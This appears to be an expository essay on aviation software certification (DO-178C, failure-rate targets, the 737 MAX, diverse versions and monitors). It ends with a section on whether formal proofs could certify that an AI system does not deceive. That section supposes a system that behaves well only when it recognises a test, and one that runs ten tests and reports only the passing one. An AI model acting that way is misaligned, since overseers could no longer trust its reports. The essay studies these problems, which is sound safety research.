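Regulators certify complete aircraft and engines, not software by itself. This makes sense because the same software can be harmless in one aircraft and dangerous in another. For example, if a manufacturer moves fuel software from an aircraft with a hand-operated valve to one without, a failure may have worse effects, and software that met the level B objectives would not be good enough if the new aircraft needed level A. Regulators can authorize a piece of equipment against a published technical standard, but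 installing it in an aircraft still needs approval. For a new aircraft, the regulator and the manufacturer first agree which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how to comply.

This process protects well against honest mistakes, because several people would have to overlook the same one. It protects much less well against dishonesty. Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck a Lean proof, but a review meeting can't be repeated exactly, and the signed record looks the same whether the review was careful, careless or never took place. The reviewers may be independent of the author, but they often work for the same company and face the same deadline. In effect, the regulator has to judge whether the company is competent and honest.

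### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

DO-178C lists what manufacturers must show but rarely explains why showing it makes an aircraft safe. Holloway found that even the official rationale gives little reason for requiring statement coverage at level C, except that it was "deemed satisfactory". He set out to reconstruct the missing argument in a project that NASA and the FAA began in 2012. In outline, it goes like this:

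1. The system requirements include everything the software must do for the aircraft to be safe enough.
2. The high-level requirements correctly express the system requirements.
3. The executable program meets the high-level requirements.
4. Therefore, the software does what safety requires of it.

DO-178C deals only with the second and third steps. The safety engineers have to establish the first under separate guidance. If they leave out a hazard, the software team can meet all 71 objectives and still end up correctly implementing dangerous requirements. If they assign the wrong level, such as D instead of A for the fuel software, the team will do far less checking than the risk calls for.

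Holloway then asked what each objective contributes. In a preliminary classification of the 71 objectives at level A, he put them into three groups:

| Role in the argument | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supports correctness directly | 21 | The executable program complies with the high-level requirements |
| Supports confidence in that evidence | 36 | The tests exercise every statement |
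| Sets the context | 14 | The team has defined the activities of its software processes |

Holloway counts test coverage as support for confidence because a program could be correct even if the tests missed half its statements. On this count, only 21 objectives bear directly on whether the software is correct. About half concern how much to trust the evidence, and much of that is process evidence. Level D has 8 objectives about correctness, 10 about confidence and 8 about context, so most of the objectives that Level A adds to Level D concern confidence.

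In the finished reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon conclude that level A differs from level B only in the confidence it requires. A team that moves from B to A needs stronger reasons to believe what it has already established about what the software does, but it does not have to establish anything new.

They could not recover the reasons for many objectives. They had resolved not to guess, so in those places they argue little more than that meeting the objectives is sufficient. Guesses would have caused a dispute, because members of the committee that wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. The members agreed even less about why an objective applies at one level and not another. The committee was large and open to anyone, with about 110 regular participants in 2009 from manufacturers, regulators and toolmakers. It made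 decisions by near-unanimity, but members could vote for the same objective for different reasons.

Holloway and Graydon also point out that every branch of the argument ends in documents, and that the guidance partly assumes the quality of those documents. For example, no objective directly requires showing that the high-level requirements are complete. They suspect this helps explain why some assessors reportedly ask for much more work than others.

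*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under the standard. Holloway argues that the reasons for this success still matter, because people who don't know why a method has succeeded can't accurately predict whether it will keep succeeding. Leaving the reasons unstated already causes trouble when a manufacturer proposes an alternative method, which has to satisfy an objective's unwritten intent. Someone who thought MC/DC was only about thorough testing could replace it with a method that tests more thoroughly and lose the detailed requirements and the search for unreachable code.

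The separation between safety engineers and software teams may also become harder to maintain. It works when the safety engineers can give the software team a complete written list of what they need from the software. As aircraft functions move into software and depend more on one another, Holloway and Graydon expect the two groups may have to work much more closely together, and they question whether separate processes will remain possible.

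## How much confidence certification can justify

DO-178C requires more evidence at level A than at level B, but it doesn't state how unlikely a dangerous failure becomes as a result. The rules for the whole aircraft set a target of one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for each kind of catastrophic failure. Nobody can measure a rate that low before an aircraft enters service, and people have argued for more than thirty years about whether certification gives good grounds for believing that an aircraft meets the target.

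### Where the target comes from

Regulators want each catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Rushby explains how to turn this into a maximum failure rate. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten critical systems, each of which could fail catastrophically in ten ways. If these hundred kinds of failure together are to happen no more than about once in 10 million hours, each can happen at most once in a billion hours.

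Accident history leads to the same figure. The generation of aircraft before software became widespread had about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Dividing that tenth among a hundred possible failures gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

Fleets have since outgrown these assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. A type of failure that exactly meets the target has about a 10% chance of happening somewhere in that fleet, so a hundred such types would cause about ten catastrophes on average. The official guidance calls the target figure an aid to engineering judgment, and it is too rough to be much more. But even a target a hundred times less strict would be very hard to confirm by testing.

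### Why testing cannot confirm it

Testers cannot practically show that software fails less than once per 10⁹ hours just by running it. If its true failure rate were 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours would be *e* to the power −*t*/10⁹. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, which takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on ten thousand computers.

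Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten reliability testing and found none that helped enough. Running the software faster than in flight is difficult because a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second and tends to use most of its computer's capacity. The test must also check each output, which can take longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that computers have since become much faster and cheaper. They add that with very long simulated tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges the outputs can be trusted.

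Testers could instead fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement, but the gains shrink as testing continues. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed in 1993, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

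A manufacturer's earlier successes don't add much confidence either. Suppose all ten programs built with a development method met the target, and nobody had any opinion about the method beforehand. A standard formula then gives a probability of 11/12 that the next program will meet the target too, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new program resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones met the target.

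Testing gives high confidence only to people who already had strong reasons for it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another *t* hours. A thousand hours without failure would justify even odds for the next thousand, but it gives almost no evidence about the next billion.

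The committees that wrote the predecessors of DO-178C had already considered methods for estimating the probability of remaining software errors, but judged none reliable enough and set no numerical requirements. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. Some people have since used their argument to defend DO-178B, saying that nobody can fairly demand an impossible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must think it leads to fewer accidents, and that this is already a claim about probability.

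### The probability of perfection

DO-178C's objectives are about correctness, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer. A program with one bug may fail every day or once in a century, depending on how often the aircraft encounters the situation that triggers the bug.

Rushby adopts an answer from Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, who treat the evidence as support for the claim that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously. A program that is correct, in the sense that it meets its written requirements, can still fail dangerously if those requirements leave out something that matters for safety. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but people can believe it to some degree. This degree of belief is called the probability of perfection, and it should be higher for level A software than for level B.

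This belief also limits the probability of failure. Software can fail because it is perfect and fails anyway, which is impossible by definition, or because it is imperfect and one of its faults causes a failure. Only the latter contributes, so:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

(The sign is ≤ because assessors can usually give only upper limits for the two factors.) Different industries have relied on different factors:

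| Approach | P(imperfect) | P(failure if imperfect) | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection systems, traditionally | 1, assumed | 10⁻³, from testing | 10⁻³ per demand |
| Rushby's cheaper alternative for nuclear systems | 10⁻¹, from modest assurance | 10⁻², from less testing | 10⁻³ per demand |
| Aviation, if it is to meet its target | 10⁻⁹, from DO-178 | 1, assumed | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
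| Aviation, as Rushby estimated in 2011 | 10⁻⁴, from DO-178 | 10⁻³, from testing the whole aircraft | 10⁻⁷ per hour |

(A demand is an occasion when a protection system has to act, for example by shutting down a reactor.)

The aviation approach assumes the worst about imperfect software, so meeting the target depends entirely on confidence that the software is perfect. Nobody could reasonably be that sure of a large program. Rushby instead based his estimate on experience. Software had been involved in several incidents on systems with far fewer than a billion hours in service, so he put the actual failure rate at around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, though they take no credit for this under DO-178B. He thought it plausible that this testing kept the second factor, the failure rate of imperfect software, below 10⁻³ per hour. Together, these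 figures give a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴ for level A.

Even a 10⁻⁴ probability that a program has a dangerous fault is probably too optimistic. At that rate, several incidents would suggest that tens of thousands of such programs were in service. The calculation also mixes rates per hour with probabilities per demand, and Rushby admits to taking shortcuts.

By 2017 Rushby had concluded that no credible values in the formula reach 10⁻⁹ per hour. He went back to what the regulators originally wanted, which was no catastrophic failure in the life of the fleet. The probability that software survives *n* flights is:

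P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose assessors are 90% sure that the software is perfect, and that if it is imperfect, its probability *f* of failing on a given flight is one in a million. It then has a 99.9% chance of completing its first 10,000 flights without failing. Over 100 million flights, imperfect software would almost certainly fail, but the overall chance of no failures stays at or above 90%, because perfect software never fails.

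A 10% chance of a dangerous fault is still too high, since regulators who certify ten types of aircraft should expect one to have such a fault. Rushby answers that regulators initially need confidence only in the first months of service, not in the fleet's whole life. Perhaps a thousand test flights are enough to justify six months of service with a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. If a fault appears, investigators find it and the regulator orders a repair. Rushby believes this is the first plausible statistical explanation of why aircraft certification has succeeded. It also implies that the first passenger flights provide part of the evidence that later flights will be safe.

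### Rival explanations of the safety record

When Rushby reviewed the record in 2011, software had caused no known crash in passenger service and had prevented many. About half of all aviation deaths used to occur when pilots who had lost their bearings flew working aircraft into the ground or a mountain. A warning system that depends on software has largely ended such accidents.

DO-178B may deserve the credit, but Rushby lists several other influences. Investigators examine every accident and incident thoroughly, and what they learn goes into later designs and standards. New generations of aircraft appear only every ten or twenty years and resemble the previous ones. A few companies with long experience and a strong safety culture write most of the software, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus used to watch their suppliers closely.

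We can't separate these explanations using the record, because no airline industry has had either the standard or the culture without the other. Companies also don't publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a fault only when it causes an incident. Some of the faults in incident reports were so blatant that Rushby wondered how the software had passed DO-178B. He took this as a sign that the standard alone may not be a strong guarantee. If so, companies that outsource software to suppliers without the same traditions could meet all the objectives and still produce less safe aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there is little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. For instance, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

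Rushby found from incident reports and accounts from people in the industry that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) also distinguishes between these two sources of failure. One would expect this pattern if DO-178C works well within its scope, since it leaves the system requirements to the safety engineers.

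Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London on February 8, 2005. Two of the four engines stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel, and the aircraft gave control to whichever was "healthiest", but the one it chose had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. Another device monitored the fuel level independently, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The mistake was in the rule for deciding which computer was healthy, so a program that followed the rule exactly would have passed every check against its requirements.

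### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rushby wrote all this before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. A Lion Air plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed on March 10, 2019. In both accidents, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling.

MCAS responded to the sensor as its designers had specified, and the official reports do not blame a coding error. In their final report, from 2019, the Indonesian investigators criticized the reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about how pilots would react. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined those assumptions in a separate report that year. Boeing had graded an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", well below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognize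 the problem and correct it. It had tested this in a simulator, but without simulating the faulty sensor, which in the accidents also set off several other warnings that the pilots had to deal with. If Boeing had graded the failure as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited a one-sensor design.

The software on the 737 MAX failed catastrophically twice in less than two years of service because its requirements were wrong, a kind of failure Rushby had warned about. People can still say that no crash has resulted from certified software failing to meet its requirements, but that claim is only about correctness. Passengers need something closer to perfection, which also depends on the requirements being right.

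The accidents are also a hard test of Rushby's 2017 explanation, which relies on investigators and regulators to deal with a fault after it first appears. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The Ethiopian crash came less than five months after the first. Repairing faults can improve safety in the long run, as Rushby says, but many people may die before the repair is made.

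The House committee also blamed commercial pressure at Boeing, the company's concealment of information, and weak oversight by the FAA, which had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. These findings give some support to the view that culture and oversight contributed a good deal to the earlier record. Boeing had as much experience as any manufacturer, so a company's past record is a poor guide to whether its culture and oversight are still sound.

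### Why a second version helps less than expected

Aircraft carry spare hardware in case a component fails, and engineers can try the same approach with software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the aircraft compares the outputs and uses the majority result. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

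*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The experimenters ran every version on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. If the versions had failed independently at that rate, two or more should have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. This happened on 1,255, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

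Versions written by different teams can fail on the same inputs even if the teams never copied from each other, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on one in 10,000, because whenever one fails, the input is a hard one, on which the other has a 10% chance of failing too. Multiplying their overall failure rates would wrongly give one in a million.

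Better programs don't solve the problem, because rarer joint failures are harder to detect. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none, and people could easily conclude that the versions were independent.

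Extra versions of a program usually help. Airbus has used differently designed programs in its flight controls for many years, apparently without a critical failure in those systems. But nobody knows how much extra versions help in a particular system, so a manufacturer can't multiply the versions' failure rates and claim the product as the system's failure rate. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce. More versions don't protect against a mistake in the specification they all share, and versions written by one model may well share more errors than those written by 27 students.

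### Why a simple monitor can help more

A second component helps more predictably if it is simple enough that it might be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby took the idea from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody claimed it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The backup does much less and doesn't depend on software, so a claim that its design has no faults is at least believable.

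The pair can fail only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that the main system fails multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect.

This multiplication is valid, although multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs is not. When one ordinary program fails, the failure suggests that the situation is hard, and the other program is more likely to fail in a hard situation too. But a perfect backup handles hard and easy situations alike, so the difficulty of the situation is no evidence about whether the backup is perfect.

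If the main system fails with probability 10⁻³ and the backup is imperfect with probability 10⁻², the product is 10⁻⁵. However, both systems may use the same sensor or be based on the same misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby suggest allowing another 10⁻⁵ for such common causes, which brings the total to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving either system can then at most halve the total, because the allowance for common causes remains. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the method to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning that any faults it has would almost never cause a failure.

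An aircraft in flight can't shut down as a reactor can, so engineers can instead add a simple monitor that checks whether a complicated system is behaving safely and raises an alarm if it isn't. Other systems then ignore the faulty one, so the aircraft loses a function instead of following wrong commands. Guidelines for aircraft systems suggest that a level C system paired with a level A monitor can do a level A job. Boeing's repair to MCAS similarly compares two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. Losing MCAS for one flight is much less dangerous than having it act on a false reading.

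What the monitor checks matters as much as how well it works. If it checks only the software's requirements, it will miss mistakes in those requirements, and such mistakes cause most incidents. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the property it checks from the safety analysis of the whole aircraft. On the A340, a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm long before the engines stopped.

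A monitor can also cause harm by raising a false alarm. On May 12, 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had detected the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The reading was correct, but the monitor's designers had considered such a rate physically implausible and treated it as a sign of faulty electronics, so the system reset itself. The monitor met its specification, so a formal proof that it did would not have prevented the displays from going blank.

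## Applying proofs and certificates to a more capable system's cognition

In October 2025 a group of scientists, religious leaders, policymakers and artists called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 71,000 people have signed their call, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The ban would last until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The signatories did not specify what evidence should lead to that consensus.

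In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having to trust its author. Perhaps people could likewise accept a powerful AI system on the strength of a proof about its cognition, meaning the internal processing, including any goals and dispositions, that produces its outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed something close to this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want an AI system to come with a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a certificate that the system meets the specification if the model is right. They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence, partly because a system might recognize a test and behave well only then.

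For a proof to do as much for an AI system as it does for a theorem, four conditions have to hold:

1. People can state the desired property exactly.
2. They can model the system and its surroundings exactly.
3. A proof of feasible size exists, and someone can find it.
4. The check does not depend on the prover's good faith.

### Proofs from a prover nobody trusts

The last condition carries over from mathematics almost unchanged, since a kernel checks the proof and not its author. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that this makes language models well suited to the work, because they are good at guessing plausible proofs and the kernel rejects wrong guesses before they do harm. A more capable author is better at finding bugs in the trusted base, but people can respond by adding more checkers and using verified ones such as con-leche.

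A system could even write the proof about itself. Its recipients would then have to check that the proof is about the system they will run. Ammann raises this problem for verified products in general in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA. With proof-carrying code, the host works out from the code what the supplier has to prove. A checker could do the same with a neural network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the network computes. Further training would change the weights, so the system would need a new proof.

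People already rely on untrusted provers for single outputs. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. If a kernel accepts a proof that the program meets both requirements, nobody has to ask what the system was trying to achieve. The specification is about lists, which mathematicians can define completely, and not about anyone's cognition.

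ARIA's programme has moved towards certifying outputs, for two reasons unrelated to whether people can prove anything about an AI system's cognition. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, dropped a plan to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for this, because he expected general models to have many of the necessary skills soon. By May 2026 his successor, Ammann, also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software, hardware and models, starting with cybersecurity.

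A proof about a program is no evidence of what the program's author will do next. An AI system that negotiates contracts or runs a laboratory also produces many outputs that nobody knows how to specify. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, supports using AI to build verified tools but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. One reason is that developers who built only such tools could not compete with developers of generally capable AI.

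### Trying to specify "does not deceive"

Before anyone can prove that "this system does not deceive its overseers", someone has to turn that sentence into a formula, as the developers of Mathlib did with the Riemann hypothesis.

The simplest approach is to require that every claim the system makes is true. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines safety this way and proves that a system cannot be safe in this sense if people assume it is safe and it always matches or exceeds human capability. The definition also fails to capture deception. A system violates it by making an honest mistake about chemistry, but not by running ten tests, seeing nine fail and reporting only that the third passed.

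A better attempt is to require that the system never assert something it believes to be false. If M(*x*) stands for the system's output on input *x*, the specification might be:

```
for every input x and every claim c:
  if M(x) asserts c, then belief(M, x, c) ≥ 1/2
```

This specification is less exact than it looks because it uses two terms that nobody has defined, "asserts" and "belief". A definition of "asserts" would have to specify how to turn ordinary language into a list of claims, leaving out jokes, fiction and hypothetical examples. A definition of "belief" would have to specify how to calculate the probability that the network assigns to a claim from its weights and its internal activity on a given input. Researchers could train a second network to estimate this probability, but the specification would then be about the second network's estimates. If developers kept retraining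 a system until it met the specification, they might end up with one whose beliefs the second network estimates incorrectly.

The formula still allows the report about the third test, because the system believes what it reports. To exclude that report, one could require that the system never choose an output because the output would give an overseer a false belief. This requirement needs a theory of causation and a model of how overseers form beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues cite existing proposals for defining harm and causation formally, but concede that neither concept is easy to formalize in general.

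It would be hard to find out that a chosen formula was wrong. A system that never outputs anything satisfies all three versions, so a proof alone is not evidence that the formula captures the intended idea. Mathematicians can test a definition of a sporadic group against known facts about the group, but nobody has a similar list of facts about what a large network believes.

People can state some narrower properties exactly. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Marco Casadio and three other researchers turned part of this requirement into a set of problems for an annual contest between verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the problems. A language model converts each user's question into 30 numbers, and a small network with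 128 hidden neurons decides whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. For each such question, the researchers generated paraphrases and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

A proof of this kind is exact but covers only a small part of the law's purpose. It doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The chatbot could also recognize the question correctly and then lie.

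### The system and its surroundings

In one respect an AI system is easier to model than an aircraft, because a neural network is already a mathematical function and its weights define it exactly. But many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while computers round them, and the rounded result can depend on the order of the operations. The competition's organizers therefore test every reported counterexample on a fixed version of the software, and put those that miss by less than 0.0001 in a separate category.

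How much of a system's surroundings people have to model depends on the property they want to prove. The formula about belief covers every possible input, so it needs no model of where the inputs come from, but a proof that a system never harms anyone needs a model of everything its actions might affect. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, getting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very difficult. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk thinks that modelling human biology for this purpose would take something like a thousand years of progress, since the function of about 40% of human RNA is still unknown.

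Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be inexact. It may be deliberately cautious, covering everything that could happen and some things that couldn't, or it may spread probability over several rival models. This is reasonable as long as the model leaves out nothing important. The designers of the A300's monitor ruled out a roll that later happened, even though they were working with a familiar kind of machine. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which are the ones people are most likely to leave out of a model.

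### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Even with an exact property and an exact model, someone has to find a proof that is short enough to check. Most verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose a network has one input *x* between 0 and 1, two neurons that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, 1 − *x*), and an output that adds them together. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated bounds on the output are 0 and 2. The true output is always 1, and the bounds are loose because the calculation doesn't account for the two neurons being unable to both be large at once.

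Suppose the verifier needs to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. It can split the range of *x* in half. When *x* is between 0 and ½, the first neuron is at most ½ and the second at most 1, so the output is at most 1.5. The other half of the range gives the same limit, which completes the proof. Flyspeck's program divided ranges into smaller boxes for the same reason. A large network may need an enormous number of splits, because the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

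In the main part of the 2026 competition, thirteen verifiers faced 3,373 problems. For each one, they had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Number of weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in the box around a question's paraphrases gets the right label |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice on turning is acceptable for every situation in a given range |
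| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A picture keeps its label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| The image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | A picture keeps its label after slight changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 cases and found counterexamples in 1,182, leaving about 200 unsolved. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, came a close second. Verifiers like these are large programs, not small kernels, and eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a verifier reports that there is no counterexample, as people already do with SAT solvers.

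VGG-16 is about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so size is not the only obstacle to proofs about language models. Most of the properties in the competition concern a small region around one picture or one question. Nobody knows how to define such a region to cover every conversation in which a system might deceive someone. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every possible text. That is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten words.

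For large language models, people therefore offer other kinds of guarantee, which *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) surveys. Some cover a filter placed around the model, some hold statistically for a particular distribution of prompts, and some cover the actions that a monitor checks while the system runs. These can be useful, but none covers the worst the model itself might do.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

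A verifier can do better if it uses information about how the network works internally. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used it to shorten proofs. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.

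The networks turned out to use a simple method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use these facts by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers and assuming the least favourable order. The more of the explanation a proof used, the less calculation it needed, but the accuracy it could guarantee fell:

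| Proof | Calculation steps | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Some other proofs, about as short as the third, could guarantee only an accuracy of almost zero, even though the networks were just as accurate as before.

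The guarantees get weaker because the explanation is incomplete. Besides the algorithm, the weights contain small irregularities that look like noise. These do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how this worst case grows. The error after each layer is at most some factor times the error before it, plus the error the layer adds. If each of ten layers adds 0.01 and can triple the error it receives, the upper bound after the tenth layer is about 295, even if the real error stays tiny.

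That paper also tries to automate the method, since Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task. It uses a crosscoder, an extra network that describes activity across many layers as a combination of features that people can interpret. For language models with tens of millions of weights, the bounds are informative within some single layers but too loose to be useful for a whole model.

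A proof based on such features is also weaker because they belong to a stand-in for the model rather than the model itself. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give an example of how this can mislead an auditor. For one dangerous request, the strongest features concern growing a pathogen, so an auditor who reads them would block it. After someone replaces a word with a synonym, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. Any definition of "belief" in terms of features would have the same problem.

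Ladner and Althoff then prove limits on how far a stand-in can differ from one layer of a model when the wording changes. Retraining a stand-in for GPT-2 reduced the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the twenty strongest features provably survived a change of wording. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time. Verifiers can't yet carry these limits through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff add that a stand-in may match a model closely and still have no feature for something dangerous that the model represents.

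Other recent proofs are limited in similar ways. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds small parts of vision networks that provably behave like the whole network throughout a region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2. *BlockCert* (2025) applies a Lean theorem to the language model TinyLlama, but the error figures it uses in the theorem were measured on a set of prompts. Lean has checked the reasoning from those figures, but readers have to trust that the figures hold for other prompts.

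More capable AI systems will probably find proofs of this kind much faster, as they have in mathematics. But if a network's good behaviour depends on millions of small irregularities that happen to cancel out, there may be no short proof for them to find.

### Rice's theorem and systems built for proof

Some people argue that certifying advanced AI is impossible in principle, often citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice considered properties of what a program computes, such as never outputting a lie, and proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checking program can correctly tell for every program whether that program has it.

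*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general form of a short proof that a perfect lie checker cannot exist. For any program P and input *w*, one can write a new program that runs P on *w* and then outputs a lie if P finishes. The new program lies only if P finishes, so a perfect lie checker could determine whether any program finishes on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

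Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. A regulator doesn't need a checker that works for every program, because it can refuse any system that comes without a proof, even if some of those systems would have been safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and recommends building systems from the start so that they come with guarantees. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that Rice's theorem doesn't settle in general whether people can decide if a machine is, for example, moral or contained.

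The theorem is even less relevant to a fixed network that reads texts of limited length. Such a network always finishes, so the obstacle to checking it is the number of possible texts. An AI agent that works for weeks with notes and tools is closer to the programs Turing had in mind.

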